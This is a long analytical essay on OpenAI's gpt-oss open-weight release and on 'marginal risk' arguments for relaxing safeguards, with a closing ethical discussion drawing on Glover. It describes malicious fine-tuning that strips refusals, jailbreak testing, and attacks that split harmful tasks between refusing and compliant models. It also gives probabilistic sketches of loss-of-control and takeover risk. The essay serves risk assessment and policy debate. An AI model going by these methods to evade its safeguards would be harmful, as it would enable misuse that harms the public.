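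The published comparisons mainly use o3. Including ChatGPT Agent's scores on the same tests would have helped readers compare gpt-oss with a model that OpenAI had just treated as above its High threshold in biology.

#### Did OpenAI find the worst case?

MFT gives a useful estimate of the worst case only if OpenAI trained the model about as well as a determined attacker would. Some evidence suggests it did. OpenAI used the training methods it uses for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match. The researchers also had the model answer the same question many times and took the most common answer, which didn't improve the biology scores.

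Once refusals were removed, further training produced small gains. According to the transcription by Papernotes, the score on TroubleshootingBench rose from 23.0 per cent for the original model to 25.7 after all the extra training, and the score on ProtocolQA rose from 26.5 to 28.2. gpt-oss may already have been near its limit, or OpenAI's extra training may not have been very good. On SecureBio's virology test, the score fell from 42.2 per cent with refusals removed to 36.4 after the browsing and biology training, according to the same source. An attacker could use whichever version worked best for each task.

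Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their specialist datasets were small and incomplete, and that their tools were basic compared with systems that other researchers had found to improve performance. They also suggested that an attacker might gain more by restoring knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They had some evidence against a quick gain of this kind, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini despite being trained on only about half as much biology-related material. This also suggests that the filtering, one of the few protections that stay with an open-weight model after release, did little to lower its scores.

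OpenAI also told METR to suggest only improvements that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, a deadline that an attacker doesn't have.

#### What the tests measure

Nobody can ethically test whether a novice could make a pathogen with a model's help, so OpenAI mostly used harmless tasks that resemble difficult steps in making one, which Wallace and colleagues called "benign proxies". Written tests also quickly become too easy for models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that AI systems had rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests in this field, well above experts' scores.

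OpenAI tested gpt-oss on practical troubleshooting and took comfort from its poor scores. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject such reasoning, arguing that safety assessments that rely on the importance of tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If they are right, gpt-oss's low scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are less reassuring than OpenAI thought, and its high scores on written questions about biological threats are more worrying.

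But working with viruses poses different problems from mixing explosives, because living material has to be kept alive and uncontaminated. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues also supports OpenAI's view, though only weakly because it was small. OpenAI ran no such trial with gpt-oss, so it inferred its conclusion about help to novices from how models and experts answered written questions.

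### Did it add little to other open models?

Correcting the most obvious flaw in the comparison would strengthen OpenAI's case. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm and let it browse the web, but did neither for DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking in their own biology tests. An attacker could do both to those models. As the researchers pointed out, they therefore underestimated the worst case for the rivals, and the true lead of gpt-oss was probably smaller than they measured.

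This makes the claim about marginal risk more credible but leaves the absolute risk uncertain. If a fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 would be much more capable than the version OpenAI tested, the open models already available in 2025 were more dangerous than anyone had measured. Nobody published a test of how close those models would come to OpenAI's High threshold after the same fine-tuning.

TroubleshootingBench was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which gpt-oss clearly outperformed competing open models. On the transcribed scores, the fine-tuned model was 7.3 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, or about 40% higher. One could reasonably give this result more weight than the other three, because the test covered the sort of practical problem that novices tend to get stuck on. It was also new and used procedures that were not online, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers.

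One reason for caution is that the 7.3-point lead amounts to fewer than four of the 52 questions. Every model also scored below the experts, and fine-tuning the rivals or giving them a browser might remove part of the lead. But the unmodified gpt-oss was also significantly ahead. OpenAI's summary, that on *most* tests another open model was at or near the same level, is accurate but omits the exception.

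Whether such a lead is large enough to matter for release is a separate question from whether it is statistically significant. OpenAI gave no figure in either document for how large a lead would have been too large. Some confidence intervals were several points wide, especially in cybersecurity, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that this made it hard to say whether two models were comparable.

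The baseline also changed during the assessment. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, the best open model available when SecureBio did its work. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests. OpenAI ran its own comparison and concluded that they had caught up with the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. Part of the evidence that gpt-oss added little risk therefore came from models released during the assessment, which no outside group had tested as part of it.

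Including those models was reasonable because people could download them by August. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the release to benefit from them.

#### Differences that scores leave out

Wallace and colleagues judged how much a model adds to risk by its test scores alone, and listed this among their limitations. They mentioned that models might also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, or in how often they make things up. Its tendency to make things up makes gpt-oss look less useful to a criminal. Without web access, it gave wrong answers to 78 per cent of the factual questions in one of OpenAI's tests. A novice would have trouble spotting such errors, although web browsing reduces them.

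The larger gpt-oss model may add more risk than its scores alone would indicate, because it fits on one graphics processor, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times as large and need much more hardware. Far more people may be able to run one model privately than another with equal scores. The lower hardware requirement would matter to someone working alone at home, but hardly at all to an attacker with a seven-figure budget.

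Outside reviewers recommended that OpenAI score closed and open models in combination, counting refusals as failures. Their concern was that someone might use a strong closed-weight model for everything it doesn't refuse, and an open-weight model only to fill the gaps. The release would then add danger mainly on the few steps that closed models refuse, even if the open model is worse overall. OpenAI declined because closed models refused almost nothing in its harmless test tasks, apart from Gryphon Free Response, so the combined score would have revealed little about real malicious tasks. That seems right about the tests, but it means they couldn't measure one of the main ways open weights might add risk.

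#### From scores to harm

OpenAI's most careful statements are about capabilities. Wallace and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier, and that these results "contributed to our decision" to release it. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* goes further, stating that the results led the researchers to believe that the net new harm from the release "is limited". That conclusion also depends on factors the study did not estimate, such as how many people would try to misuse the model and whether they would otherwise use DeepSeek R1 or give up.

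Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, like Bengio, warned that a series of open-weight releases could push the frontier to High or beyond without any single large step, so developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and called for new technical protections and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. So they did not claim that their comparison would also justify the next release.

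### How much could outsiders check?

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on its malicious fine-tuning (MFT) method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from an earlier experiment on o4-mini, and they questioned the researchers for an hour. This is more outside scrutiny than many open-weight releases have received. In response, OpenAI added training data on spotting errors in laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench and replaced an outdated virology test. METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, fixed it and retested all the models.

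METR's review was deliberately limited to whether OpenAI's methods could show that an attacker had pushed gpt-oss over the threshold. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI was free to reject METR's advice.

METR made 17 recommendations and labelled six of them highly urgent. It considers that OpenAI carried out five of those and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the High capability threshold. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table shows eight.

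OpenAI reports only combined totals for all the reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled highly urgent. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's figures. If METR made 17 recommendations and considered 6 urgent, the other reviewers made only 5, so at most 11 in total could have been urgent. OpenAI may have merged some recommendations or recorded their urgency differently.

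OpenAI explained why it had rejected three of the reviewers' urgent recommendations. One concerned the combined scoring of open and closed models. Another was to rerun every test with a method that generates several attempts and keeps the best, which OpenAI declined to do because partial experiments had suggested little gain. The third was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. A reviewer had argued that the test was an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting, but OpenAI answered that removing it would leave a major gap. Keeping it also helped OpenAI's case, since it was the only established biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. But o3 also did not beat the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added in response to the review.

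METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR states that this did not change its conclusions, but it did make one material edit. In a passage about the criteria for the High threshold, OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Keeping drafts confidential is common, but here it prevented readers from learning how OpenAI's description of its own threshold had changed before release.

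Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, made a broader criticism. They thought that OpenAI's approach might seem sensible, but objected that it measured gpt-oss against a "moving target", relied on the company's internal framework and had no external oversight. The last point is a little too strong if it means that no outsider looked at the work, but fair if oversight includes the power to object. They also reported that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed had appeared since the release. This supports OpenAI's decision to test the model without its refusals, and shows that those refusals could add little to the case for releasing it.

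They added that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without publishing comparable evaluations. Developers of later models could therefore compare their models with gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had published results after malicious fine-tuning, and with newer rivals for which no such results existed.

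## When does a similar model elsewhere leave the total risk unchanged?

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models only as an extra check. Several developers have written a stronger version of the marginal risk argument into their safety policies. These policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has an equally dangerous model with less protection, because anyone who wants to do harm could use that model anyway.

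Williams and colleagues examined this reasoning in October 2025. They split it into three claims that a developer would have to establish:

1. The other model has crossed the capability threshold.
2. The other model's safeguards are weaker than the developer's own.
3. The developer could weaken its safeguards to match without meaningfully raising the total risk.

The companies' policies don't explain how to establish any of these three claims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. If a developer is 80 per cent sure of each claim and the chances of error are independent, it should be only 51 per cent sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Williams and colleagues add that competitive pressure may bias the judgement, since a developer that wants to drop an expensive safeguard has a reason to overrate its rival's model and underrate its rival's precautions.

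### Is the other model as capable?

Companies find it hard to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company assessing another company's model may have to rely on what that company has published.

Developers' own benchmark results can be misleading about how their models compare with others. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, while CAISI had committed to its set in advance and included some that were not public.

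CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar discrepancy in another Chinese open-weight model. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

Whether two models look similar depends on the test. GLM-5.2 was within 3 points of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. But on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. A developer that looked only at the mathematics scores could wrongly conclude that an open model had caught up, and relax its cyber safeguards.

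### Are its safeguards weaker?

It is hard to establish from outside how much risk a closed-weight rival's model poses, because some of its safeguards may not be visible. Companies keep some safeguards secret for competitive or security reasons, and other safeguards don't show up in the model's answers. A company that monitors accounts and quietly reports suspicious ones may look careless to a tester who only counts refusals. Williams and colleagues also note that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they probably can't measure anyone else's.

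This is much easier for an open-weight rival, because users can remove most of its safeguards. Filtering training data is a partial exception, but a developer should already have noticed its effect when testing what the model can do.

Whether a model's safeguards are weaker depends on the harm and on how the user asks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, including when the testers used a public jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals). It refused none of ten exploit-development tasks without the malicious framing. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's online service might behave differently.

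The other model also has to combine the capability with weak safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, but it was far behind the leading American models at that work. A developer of one of those leading models couldn't use Kimi K3 to argue that an equally capable and less protected model was already available.

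### Would the total stay the same?

A developer has to decide how large an increase in total risk would be "meaningful", and then estimate whether its decision would increase risk by less than that. Companies don't seem able to do this yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they had shown that their thresholds and safeguards together kept the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. None had, though Google DeepMind scored highest at 50 per cent. Half of the companies scored 10 per cent or less.

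Better risk models might eventually help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine, and in seven of them current AI systems raise the total risk. But it advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. If an estimate of the total could easily be wrong by half, it can't show that one developer's decision would change the total by only a few per cent.

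Williams and colleagues instead ask what would have to be true for the total to stay the same. For deliberate misuse, they list three conditions, all for the case where the two models are equally capable:

- Awareness: attackers know about the less protected model.
- Low switching costs: attackers can easily use it instead.
- No complementarities: attackers gain nothing from using both models.

They consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely to hold.

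The total risk depends partly on how many people know about the other model. Suppose 100 people want help with the same harmful task. Forty know of a downloadable model that will help them, and use it. The other 60 try a well-known chatbot and give up when it refuses. The chatbot's developer then removes the refusals because an equally capable model is available elsewhere. The number of people who get help rises from 40 to 100, even though neither model has become more capable.

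Awareness of unprotected models is probably growing. Government institutes now publish which open-weight models are best at hacking, and a developer that publicly cites a rival's unprotected model as its reason for relaxing its own safeguards would tell the other 60 people where to look. Still, the people who read such reports are mostly professionals, and a novice is more likely to start with whatever chatbot is already on their phone.

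### Capability is not availability

An attacker can only switch to a model that is available to them, and test scores don't measure availability. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards turned off to find out the most they could do. The publicly available versions have those safeguards turned on, so ordinary users can't get all the capabilities these scores measure.

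Access to a closed-weight model can also change. If a rival's safeguards turn out to be weak, the rival can later fix them, ban the users who exploited them, or withdraw the model. A developer that had already published an equally capable open-weight model in response could do none of this, so a comparison that was accurate on the day of release may be wrong for years afterwards.

Some companies give defenders a new model before everyone else, which further widens the gap between capability and availability. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this choice as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. Under public release, defender and attacker always have the same model, and the defender's welfare barely changes as that model improves. The defender gains when it has the newest model and the attacker has only the previous one. The game depends on estimated inputs, so its exact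 results deserve little weight, but the logic is sound. If a capability is available only through a programme for trusted defenders, releasing an equal model to the public removes their head start.

#### Why equal scores can hide differences

Hardware is the most obvious reason. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), one developer's account of using small open-weight models for coding, notes that larger models strain everyday computers. It adds that the "active" parameter count can be misleading. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, but the computer needs enough memory for all of them.

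*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the open-weight developer Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, concludes that the largest open models are mainly at risk of misuse by well-resourced attackers, who can afford to run and modify them. But less skilled attackers can use copies that someone else has modified. People without suitable hardware can use open models hosted online by companies, though they lose some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive to criminals, because the host may monitor its customers.

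Models with equal average scores can also differ in reliability on long tasks. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared GPT-5 with a small open-weight model on 30 tasks that involve software tools. Their overall success rates differed by less than half a point, but GPT-5 was clearly better at long-range planning under constraints.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar in hacking. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks. But it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus, in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An attacker who needed to carry out a whole intrusion could not simply use DeepSeek in place of Opus. AISI cautions that this comparison rests on few simulated networks,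 and that its testers didn't try to get the most out of the open models.

Price can matter in the other direction. At advertised prices, a long run on that simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone who doesn't mind failing could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Speed varies too. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) found that the leading models in its trial differed far more in speed than in quality.

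To show that its model adds little risk, a developer has to compare what a given attacker could achieve with and without the model, given the same budget, hardware and time.

### What if attackers use both models?

In the argument from availability, models are substitutes, and an attacker uses one or the other. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that models can also be complements. They divided work between strong models that refuse harmful requests and weaker ones that mostly comply. This produced harmful outputs at much higher rates than either model alone, without tricking the strong model into breaking its rules.

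In one coding test, Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3 per cent of the time on its own and Claude 3 Opus never did, but together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The marginal risk of a new model therefore depends on which other models the attacker already has. For an attacker who already had Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus added 40 percentage points, even though its score alone was zero. For an attacker who had Mixtral, an open model that succeeded about 25 per cent of the time alone, Claude 3 Opus added only about 6 points. The test questions were machine-written and another AI model graded the results, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

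*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that evaluating models one at a time may understate the danger. Later experiments in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) still found a significant gain from pairing open and closed 2025 models, though the gain was generally smaller when the open model was stronger. This makes sense because an open model that can do most of a task leaves less for the closed one to contribute.

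There is also evidence that combining models often doesn't help. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) studied systems that collect answers from several models and pick one. Across 67 models, on tasks with checkable answers, these systems rarely beat the best single model, partly because the models tended to fail on the same questions. But Chen's systems choose between complete answers, while Jones and colleagues split a task among models. Their gain also came largely from differences in what the models would refuse, which don't arise with ordinary mathematics questions.

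Williams and colleagues cite the 2024 experiments as a reason to think two risky models may be worse than one. The experiments are imperfect evidence for this because only one model in each pair was unrestricted. Two equally capable models without safeguards might add little to each other, particularly if they have the same weaknesses.

If an attacker can get much of the benefit of a strong model without making it break its rules, as in the experiments, then releasing the model adds risk even if it reliably refuses harmful requests. Removing those refusals would also add less risk than it seems, because the attacker was already getting round them. A developer could therefore use the same finding to argue against releasing a model and in favour of relaxing its safeguards after release. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the task an attacker can disguise as innocent work, and each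 developer would have to test that for its own model and the open models available at the time.

### Accidents grow with the number of users

So far, this section has assumed that someone is looking for a model that will help them do harm. That assumption doesn't hold for accidents, because a person asking a chatbot for medical advice won't switch to a competitor to get worse advice.

Suppose two companies' chatbots have 100 million users each. One seriously harms 10 users per million, or 1,000 people, while the other harms 2 per million, or 200 people, because it has better safeguards. If the safer company drops its safeguards to match, the combined total rises by 800, from 1,200 to 2,000, even though an equally harmful chatbot was already available. Williams and colleagues apply this reasoning to bad health advice, help with suicide attempts, and delusions that conversations with chatbots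 may encourage. They also suggest that harms from the way AI changes institutions and incentives could grow with each additional deployment.

The total risk would stay the same if a new product attracted only people who were already using an equally unsafe one. A developer could make that case with data on where its users come from. The case is less plausible for a product that brings in many new users.

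Accidents with open-weight models are also harder to correct. A company can fix a fault in a closed service for everyone at once, but a fix for an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that businesses can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it on harmless data. Each business that fine-tunes the model therefore adds some risk of an accident, even if similar models are already available.

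### Several developers and the loss of control

The premise is also weak for loss of control, where the danger comes from the AI system's own behaviour. Each system can fail by itself, so another developer's dangerous system doesn't replace this one. Suppose each of two systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one is 0.99 × 0.99, so the total risk is 1.99 per cent, nearly double. With n such systems:

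total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

The risk added by each additional developer can become small. Suppose every developer has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and only a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe by then. If the outcome depends only on whether the first such system is safe, the chance of catastrophe with n developers is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

| Developers | Total, 1% each | Added by the last one | Total, high-risk example | Added by the last one |
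|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00 points | 72.00% | 72.00 points |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 points | 86.40% | 14.40 points |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

In the high-risk example, the third developer adds only 2.88 points because more than one developer would be enough to cause the harm. In the low-risk example, the third developer adds almost as much as the first. This makes it difficult for a developer to appeal to marginal risk. If it thinks the risk from each developer is low, its own contribution is nearly as large as if it were alone. If it thinks its contribution is small because the others will probably cause a catastrophe anyway, it believes there is already an emergency.

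The example also assumes that a new developer doesn't affect the others. If a third company made all of them rush, so that each had only a 5 per cent chance of making its system safe, the total risk would rise by 7.84 percentage points, from 86.4 to 94.24 per cent. If instead the newcomer didn't make the others rush, was as likely as they were to finish first, and had a 50 per cent chance of making its own system safe, the total would fall to about 76 per cent. This is the strongest argument for a careful company to join a race, but it depends on the company being much safer than the others, so it no longer applies if the company lowers its safeguards to match theirs.

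#### When the risks are correlated

The calculations so far treat developers' failures as independent. In reality, they train similar systems on similar data, so one hidden flaw could affect them all. For two systems:

total risk = risk from A + risk from B − chance that both cause a catastrophe

If two systems each have a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, and either both do or neither does, the total risk is 1 per cent and the second system adds nothing. But a shared cause doesn't necessarily lower the total much. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the common training method is flawed, and if it is, each system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each system alone still has a 1 per cent risk, but together they have a 1.9 per cent risk, almost the same as if they were independent. The second system adds little only if a flaw that led one system to cause a catastrophe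 would almost certainly lead the other to do so too.

There is some evidence that AI systems from different companies make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Chen reports that all 67 models failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test, more than twice the rate he predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. Errors in forecasting and mathematics are very different from an AI system escaping human control, so these numbers can't be used directly in the formula, but they do suggest that complete independence is a bad assumption.

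Williams and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that escaped systems might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code, so that two could be more than twice as bad as one. Nobody has good data on this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves out loss of control because it finds no substantial evidence that open release makes the risk worse than closed release does. That finding compares two ways of releasing a model and doesn't show that one more model of either kind is harmless.

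### Where the premise holds

The clearest case is a new open-weight model that closely resembles an existing one. Suppose a widely known open model can already help with a particular harmful task, copies that don't refuse harmful requests are easy to find, and the relevant attackers have the hardware to run it. A company fine-tunes the model to answer customers' questions in Portuguese and publishes the result. If the new version isn't smaller, cheaper or better at the harmful task, attackers gain almost nothing from it, and withholding it would protect hardly anyone from misuse.

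The premise also holds better for experts than for novices. A professional criminal group probably knows which open models are good, can rent the hardware and can cope with awkward software. A novice may not be able to do any of this. That makes the argument harder for developers to use in biology, where OpenAI's High threshold is specifically about help to novices.

A closed-weight developer can sometimes use the argument too, if it keeps the change narrow. If a popular open model answers a certain kind of chemistry question just as well, refusing to answer mostly inconveniences students. The developer could start answering such questions while still monitoring accounts and refusing the harder requests that the open model can't handle.

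## Does it excuse a developer that others already supply the capability?

Suppose a developer has established the facts it needs. An equally capable open-weight model is already public, everyone who wants to misuse such a model knows about it and can run it, and a second model wouldn't help them any further. The developer could then argue for release like this:

1. Withholding the new model would prevent almost no harm, because people would do the same harm with the existing one.
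2. Releasing the new model would benefit other people.
3. A developer should choose whichever option has the better consequences.
4. So the developer should release the model.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. Most of the moral objections are to premise 3, which excludes promises, fairness and shared responsibility from consideration. It is easy to overlook because it sounds like common sense. Premise 2 can also be false, even if only consequences matter.

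### Counting benefits and harms the same way

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary published a few weeks after gpt-oss was released, makes a strong case for the benefits of open weights. Auditors and regulators who have a model's weights can look for hidden faults. Specialists can adapt the model to medicine or law, and small businesses can use it without sending confidential data to its developer. By August 2025, people had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. According to the commentary, if the best models stay closed, everyone else will depend on a handful of companies, in what it calls "digital feudalism".

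The commentary goes further than OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It objects to releasing open models only when they are weaker than the best closed ones, and argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. Governments should restrict a model, it argues, only if there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures, such as having DNA synthesis companies check their orders, can't reduce. It would accept requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release and to document their decision.

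The argument in AI Frontiers rested partly on the view that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim was contestable in August 2025 and is harder to defend now, at least for hacking, since Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in their operations. The demand for good evidence is also more convincing as a limit on governments than as advice to developers. A government needs strong reasons to forbid something, but a company can withhold a model on much weaker grounds, particularly when it couldn't take the model back after release.

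Premises 1 and 2 are also in tension. If an existing model is good enough for criminals, it is probably good enough for most honest users too. The 160,000 versions of Qwen show how useful open models are, but also that people who wanted a capable open model already had one.

Suppose open models of a certain quality bring $10 billion of benefits and $4 billion of expected harm a year, and one more such model raises each figure by 1 per cent. The new model adds $100 million of benefits and $40 million of expected harm, which is still a reason to release it. But a developer that compared the full $10 billion of benefits with the $40 million of harm would make the benefits look 250 times as large as the harm, when they are 2.5 times as large.

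A release can add more than marginal benefits even when it adds only marginal harm. A hospital may need a clear licence, technical support or a supplier that its regulator trusts, while a criminal needs none of these. A developer that uses this difference to justify a release should say which users' needs the existing models don't meet, and why.

### Accepting a large cost

Some people who worry mainly about losing control of AI systems have a case for open release that doesn't depend on premise 1. One of them estimated in 2025 that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would lead to about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, averaging over possible outcomes. The estimate compares a world that has such models with one in which nobody releases them and closed-weight models have good safeguards. It therefore covers the harm from the whole class of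 models, not the harm one more release would add.

Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. For example, an additional 0.33 per cent chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, roughly the toll of COVID-19, would produce about 100,000 expected deaths a year. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimator doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large, but thought release would probably still do more good than harm, because outside researchers could study the models and the public would take more notice of what AI can do. Both might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The estimator put that risk at roughly 30 per cent and thought that AI might, in total, kill 20 per cent of humanity in expectation.

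With these numbers, the benefits can easily outweigh the harms. Twenty per cent of 8.2 billion people is 1.64 billion, so release would make up for a year's deaths if it reduced the eventual toll by one part in 16,000. But nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. If publishing the weights also helped other companies build dangerous systems sooner, and this raised the toll by one part in 16,000, release would cause twice as many deaths as originally estimated and prevent none.

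The estimator did not recommend release, judging the deaths too many and the benefit too uncertain. A company that caused so many deaths would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. Premise 3 leaves out this moral limit, which concerns who may decide as well as what the result would be. The estimator also wanted any company that released such a model to filter virology from its training data and support stricter screening of DNA orders. If companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, much of the case for accepting the deaths would disappear.

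### The second careless laboratory

Critics of marginal risk compare AI developers to a laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. They point out that the laboratory's director couldn't excuse this by saying that another laboratory is just as careless, and they accuse AI developers of making that excuse. "Everyone else does it" is sometimes a fair defence, for instance for turning up late to a party, but hardly ever for endangering people's lives.

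The judgement about the laboratory is surely right, but it doesn't refute the argument for release. One such laboratory has an 11.4 per cent chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two together have a 21.4 per cent chance. The second adds 10 percentage points, so anyone who calculated its marginal risk properly would want to close it. When risks add up like this, as they do for accidents and usually for loss of control, the analogy is a good answer to a developer that cites a rival's recklessness.

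For misuse, a closer comparison is a scientist who republishes the genome of a dangerous virus that anyone can already download from a public database. Republishing it may be tasteless or set a bad example, but it's hard to identify anyone it makes worse off.

Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity research occasionally accept this reasoning. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas work with a new pathogen would create a new risk. But strict regulation stops those laboratories from simply declaring their own contribution small and carrying on, which AI developers are much freer to do.

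Some defenders of AI companies reply that the critics have misunderstood why people work there. They say employees believe their work reduces risk, not just that it adds little, for instance because a careful company might develop powerful AI before a careless one. This is a respectable argument, but it needs evidence that the company makes the outcome safer. The critics answer that they aren't judging individual employees. They object to making marginal risk an official standard, because companies that don't make the outcome safer can use it too.

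### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, Polish translation). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover pointed out that accepting this excuse would let us defend almost any wrong act, including contract killing, because someone else will always be willing to do it. Yet he found the excuse hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

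Glover distinguished this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To show what is wrong with that claim, he imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit eats one villager's meal. A week later the bandits return with moral qualms and find 100 beans on every plate. This time each bandit takes one bean from each plate, because nobody can notice the loss of a single bean. They leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that we should count a harm too small to notice as a fraction of the total, not as zero.

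The example of the bandits who steal beans fits a group of developers that each add a small amount of new risk better than it fits a developer that releases one more model. A bandit who stays at home saves the villagers 100 beans, but he saves them nothing if another bandit would have taken his place. The developer releasing one more model claims to be like the bandit who would have been replaced.

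For the scientist who would be replaced, Glover looked instead at the side effects of his choice:

- He could do something more useful with his time, while the person who would have replaced him might not.
- If he refuses on principle, his colleagues may think a little less of weapons research.
- He can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he takes the job against his own better judgement, he may become used to deceiving himself and others.

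Most of these points apply to companies. A developer that withholds a model can assign its engineers to other work, and its example may persuade another company to hold back. The point about hypocrisy is less clear. In the version of its policy that Williams and colleagues quote, Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it would also press the US government to regulate. A company can follow lax rules while asking for stricter ones that bind everybody without being inconsistent, though some people would find that hypocritical.

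Side effects don't always make refusal the better choice. Glover admitted that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting the job. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's notes for an ethics course, explains that he thought an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong.

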